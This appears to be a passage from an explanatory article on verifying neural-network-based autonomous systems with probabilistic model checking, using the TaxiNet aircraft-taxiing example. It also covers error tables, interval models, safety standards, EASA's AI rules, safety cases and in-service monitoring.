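When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, for example, misreadings make it turn right with probability 27% and left with probability 12%. The network's size doesn't affect the check, because the model contains only the network's readings. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, yet the model checker PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to check 30 steps.

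Păsăreanu and colleagues show the failure probabilities only in graphs, but they print the complete model. Solving it for ten steps from a centred start gives a probability of about 8% that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and about 10% that it turns too far. These numbers are weak evidence about Boeing's aircraft, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong turn moves a centred aircraft into the next position class.

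The model is more useful for comparing designs. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that inspects values inside the network and rejects pictures the network is likely to misread. About 82% of the pictures pass. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. With the guard, the probability of leaving the taxiway within ten steps falls to about 4.6%, and the probability of turning too far falls to about 4.5%.

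The guard also exposes the model's weakest assumption, that each picture's error is independent of the last. If 17.9% of pictures fail independently, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in 30 million. But if the guard rejects a picture because the sun is shining into the lens, it will probably reject the next nine too. Persistent errors are also more dangerous for steering, because an aircraft that misreads its heading once can correct itself at the next step.

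An error with a zero in the table may still be possible. TaxiNet never read a left heading as a right one in 2,101 pictures, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, but the true rate could still be about one in 700. That difference barely matters when the failure probabilities are several per cent, but it would matter for a network good enough to use.

### One table for day and night

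The tables are also reliable only if the test pictures are a fair sample of what the camera will see. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones.

They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline in two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the results are for the worst such start:

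| First period | Second period | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in daylight by a factor of ten and understates the risk in darkness by nearly half. It treats the light as changing at random from one step to the next, which does not happen at any airport. With separate tables, an operator could restrict the system to good light and claim a risk of 3% instead of 31%.

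Watson and colleagues proved a bound for trips on which nobody can predict the light. It relies on a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be. If the condition holds at the start of any period, the failure probability in that period must be at most $\epsilon$, and the condition must hold again afterwards for an aircraft that gets through. The failure probability over $k$ periods, in any order, is then at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. With a limit of 1% per period, the failure probability over ten periods is at most 9.6%.

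Splitting the data removes a source of error only if someone has thought of that source. The bright pictures may still mix dry and wet pavement, and if no picture shows snow, neither table covers snow.

### Probabilities that err towards caution

Even for familiar conditions, measured probabilities are uncertain. A common remedy is to make failures more likely in the model than they seem to be in reality, but the resulting safety estimate isn't always cautious. For example, from some cells, one Racetrack driver reached the goal more often on an extra slippery road than on the normal one.

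An interval MDP is safer because it allows for the worst probabilities within given ranges. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) built such ranges from data, using Clopper-Pearson intervals around the probability of each reading. This guarantees, with a stated confidence in the data, that the probability of success is at least a stated value.

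Caution can make the guaranteed probability of success lower than the success rate in simulation. In one test, an agent had to walk to a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.58, although every simulated run succeeded.

Peper and colleagues also tested whether an old model still fits a new environment. They collected 1,000 runs in each environment and calculated the probability that the new reading probabilities lay within the old ranges. The result was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four unchanged environments, and 0 for all ten environments with strongly biased readings, where the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of its runs.

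This is a good result for large changes, but the experiment left out smaller ones because the researchers couldn't establish which of them invalidated the model. The score is also the median over all states, so it could stay high even if the readings became much worse in only a few places, such as a bend with a confusing road marking.

### Does the deployed agent act like the checked one?

Engineers may round a network's weights to fit a smaller processor, or change the code around the network. In the taxiing system of Katz and colleagues, other software crops each picture, shrinks it and adjusts its brightness before the controller receives it. A new camera driver could change the aircraft's behaviour even if the network stayed the same.

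The answer is to check the complete program that will run in the vehicle and compare the two versions on recorded inputs. If both choose the same action for a million independently sampled pictures, then with 95% confidence they differ on fewer than about three in a million pictures of that kind. Every update requires a new comparison, and a new check if the actions differ.

This doesn't work for an agent that goes on learning after deployment. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls training an agent first and verifying it later "conceptually unsatisfactory". In one example, a delivery robot discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts the route is safe only because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that agents keep measuring how well their model matches the real environment,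 so that the verifier can mark such a route as uncertified. This is a research agenda, not yet a tested system. Until something like it works, the safest course is to freeze the network between checks.

### Is the calculation sound?

A model checker can give a wrong result because value iteration stops too early, a statistical interval is unsound, or the program has a bug. Of the five premises, the correctness of the checker's result is still the easiest to defend, because it can be tested without the real system. Sound methods exist for most of the calculations, and anyone with the model file can repeat them with a second tool. A mistake in the model itself is harder to find this way, since both tools would read the same file. Having a second person write the model again from the task description can help.

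### What standards and regulators ask for

Older safety standards concentrate on malfunctions. ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, covers component faults, but a neural network can steer a car into a wall while every component works as designed. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that no certification method for systems based on machine learning existed at the time.

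ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this kind, which arise without any fault. Tambon and colleagues objected that its preliminary version had no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. The full standard, published in 2022, distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones, and manufacturers have to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Model checking can help with the known ones, since someone has to know about a scenario to model it. Finding the unknown ones takes exploratory simulation and driving on real roads.

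ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer largely chooses the evidence, and must also define measurements that show whether the argument still holds once the system is in service. None of these standards requires probabilistic model checking, so a manufacturer who uses it has to explain why the result is relevant.

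The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation in November 2025. The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, including those based on supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

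EASA added reinforcement learning and advanced automation to its guidance only in June 2026, in a concept paper. Binding rules are therefore closer for a network like TaxiNet, which learns from labelled pictures, than for an agent that learns by trial and error. EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. The EU has since postponed the act's requirements for high-risk AI in products to August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

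### Where the result stands in a safety case

In a safety case, the model-checking result supports one claim in the middle of the argument: in the modelled situations, the checked agent fails with at most a certain probability. Other evidence has to connect that claim to the real vehicle. For the taxiing system, the case might look like this:

| Premise | Evidence before use | Observation in service that would count against it |
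|---|---|---|
| The property captures the harm | Accident records, review by pilots and ground staff | An incident that violates no checked property |
| The model covers the situations | Airport surveys, recorded taxi runs | A situation or transition that the model lacks |
| The probabilities are right or cautious | Error tables from new pictures, sorted by conditions | Misreadings outside the assumed ranges |
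| The deployed agent acts like the checked one | Comparison on recorded pictures | A different action for the same picture |
| The calculation is sound | Sound methods, a second tool | None, since service data do not test it directly |

Doubt about the premises limits how small a risk such a case can support. Suppose the calculated risk is one in 100,000 per taxi run, and engineers are 95% sure that all five premises hold. If one of them fails, the risk might be one in 100. The overall risk is then

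$$0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0005,$$

about fifty times the calculated one. Improving the network until the calculated risk is one in a million would hardly change this total, because almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt.

Engineers can reduce doubt about whether a model's results hold for the real system by combining evidence that would fail for different reasons. A test on a real taxiway can include glare and wet pavement even if nobody thought to model them. But showing that the risk is no more than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is more than such tests can provide. Model checking covers rare combinations of modelled events that a test would probably never produce. A realistic simulator falls between the two, and it may share the model's errors if the same people built both from the same data.

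### Testing the assumptions in service

Crashes are too rare to show quickly that a model is wrong. In the example of the slippery stretches, the model predicts two crashes per million kilometres. If a fleet has four crashes in its first million kilometres, the real risk may be twice the predicted one, but a correct model would still give a 14% chance of four or more.

The assumptions behind the prediction are much easier to test. Suppose the car brakes ten times on each stretch and the model assumes that 5% of these attempts fail. A million kilometres includes 2,000 stretches, or 20,000 attempts, of which about 1,000 should fail. If the real rate is 6%, about 1,200 will fail. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about 60 if the attempts are independent, though it could move it somewhat further if failures cluster on the worst stretches. The engineer can then put 6% into the model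 and recalculate the crash probability without waiting for more crashes.

A taxiing aircraft could compare each camera estimate with its position from a precise satellite receiver. The comparisons would give new error tables for each airport and each kind of weather, and show how long misreadings last, which the original tables leave out. If TaxiNet read a left heading as a right one even once, the zero for that error in its table would be wrong.

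Regulators have begun to plan for this kind of follow-up. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, expected that an AI system for detecting other aircraft could be certified early in 2026, and that its safety would be assessed continuously once it was in service.

Human supervision can hide failures from such monitoring. If a pilot takes over whenever the aircraft drifts, the aircraft may never leave the taxiway, and the record will show no failures. But the engineer can start the model from the position and heading at each takeover and calculate how likely the agent was to fail without the takeover. A failure probability of 40% is evidence of a serious problem, while 0.1% suggests a cautious pilot or a danger missing from the model.
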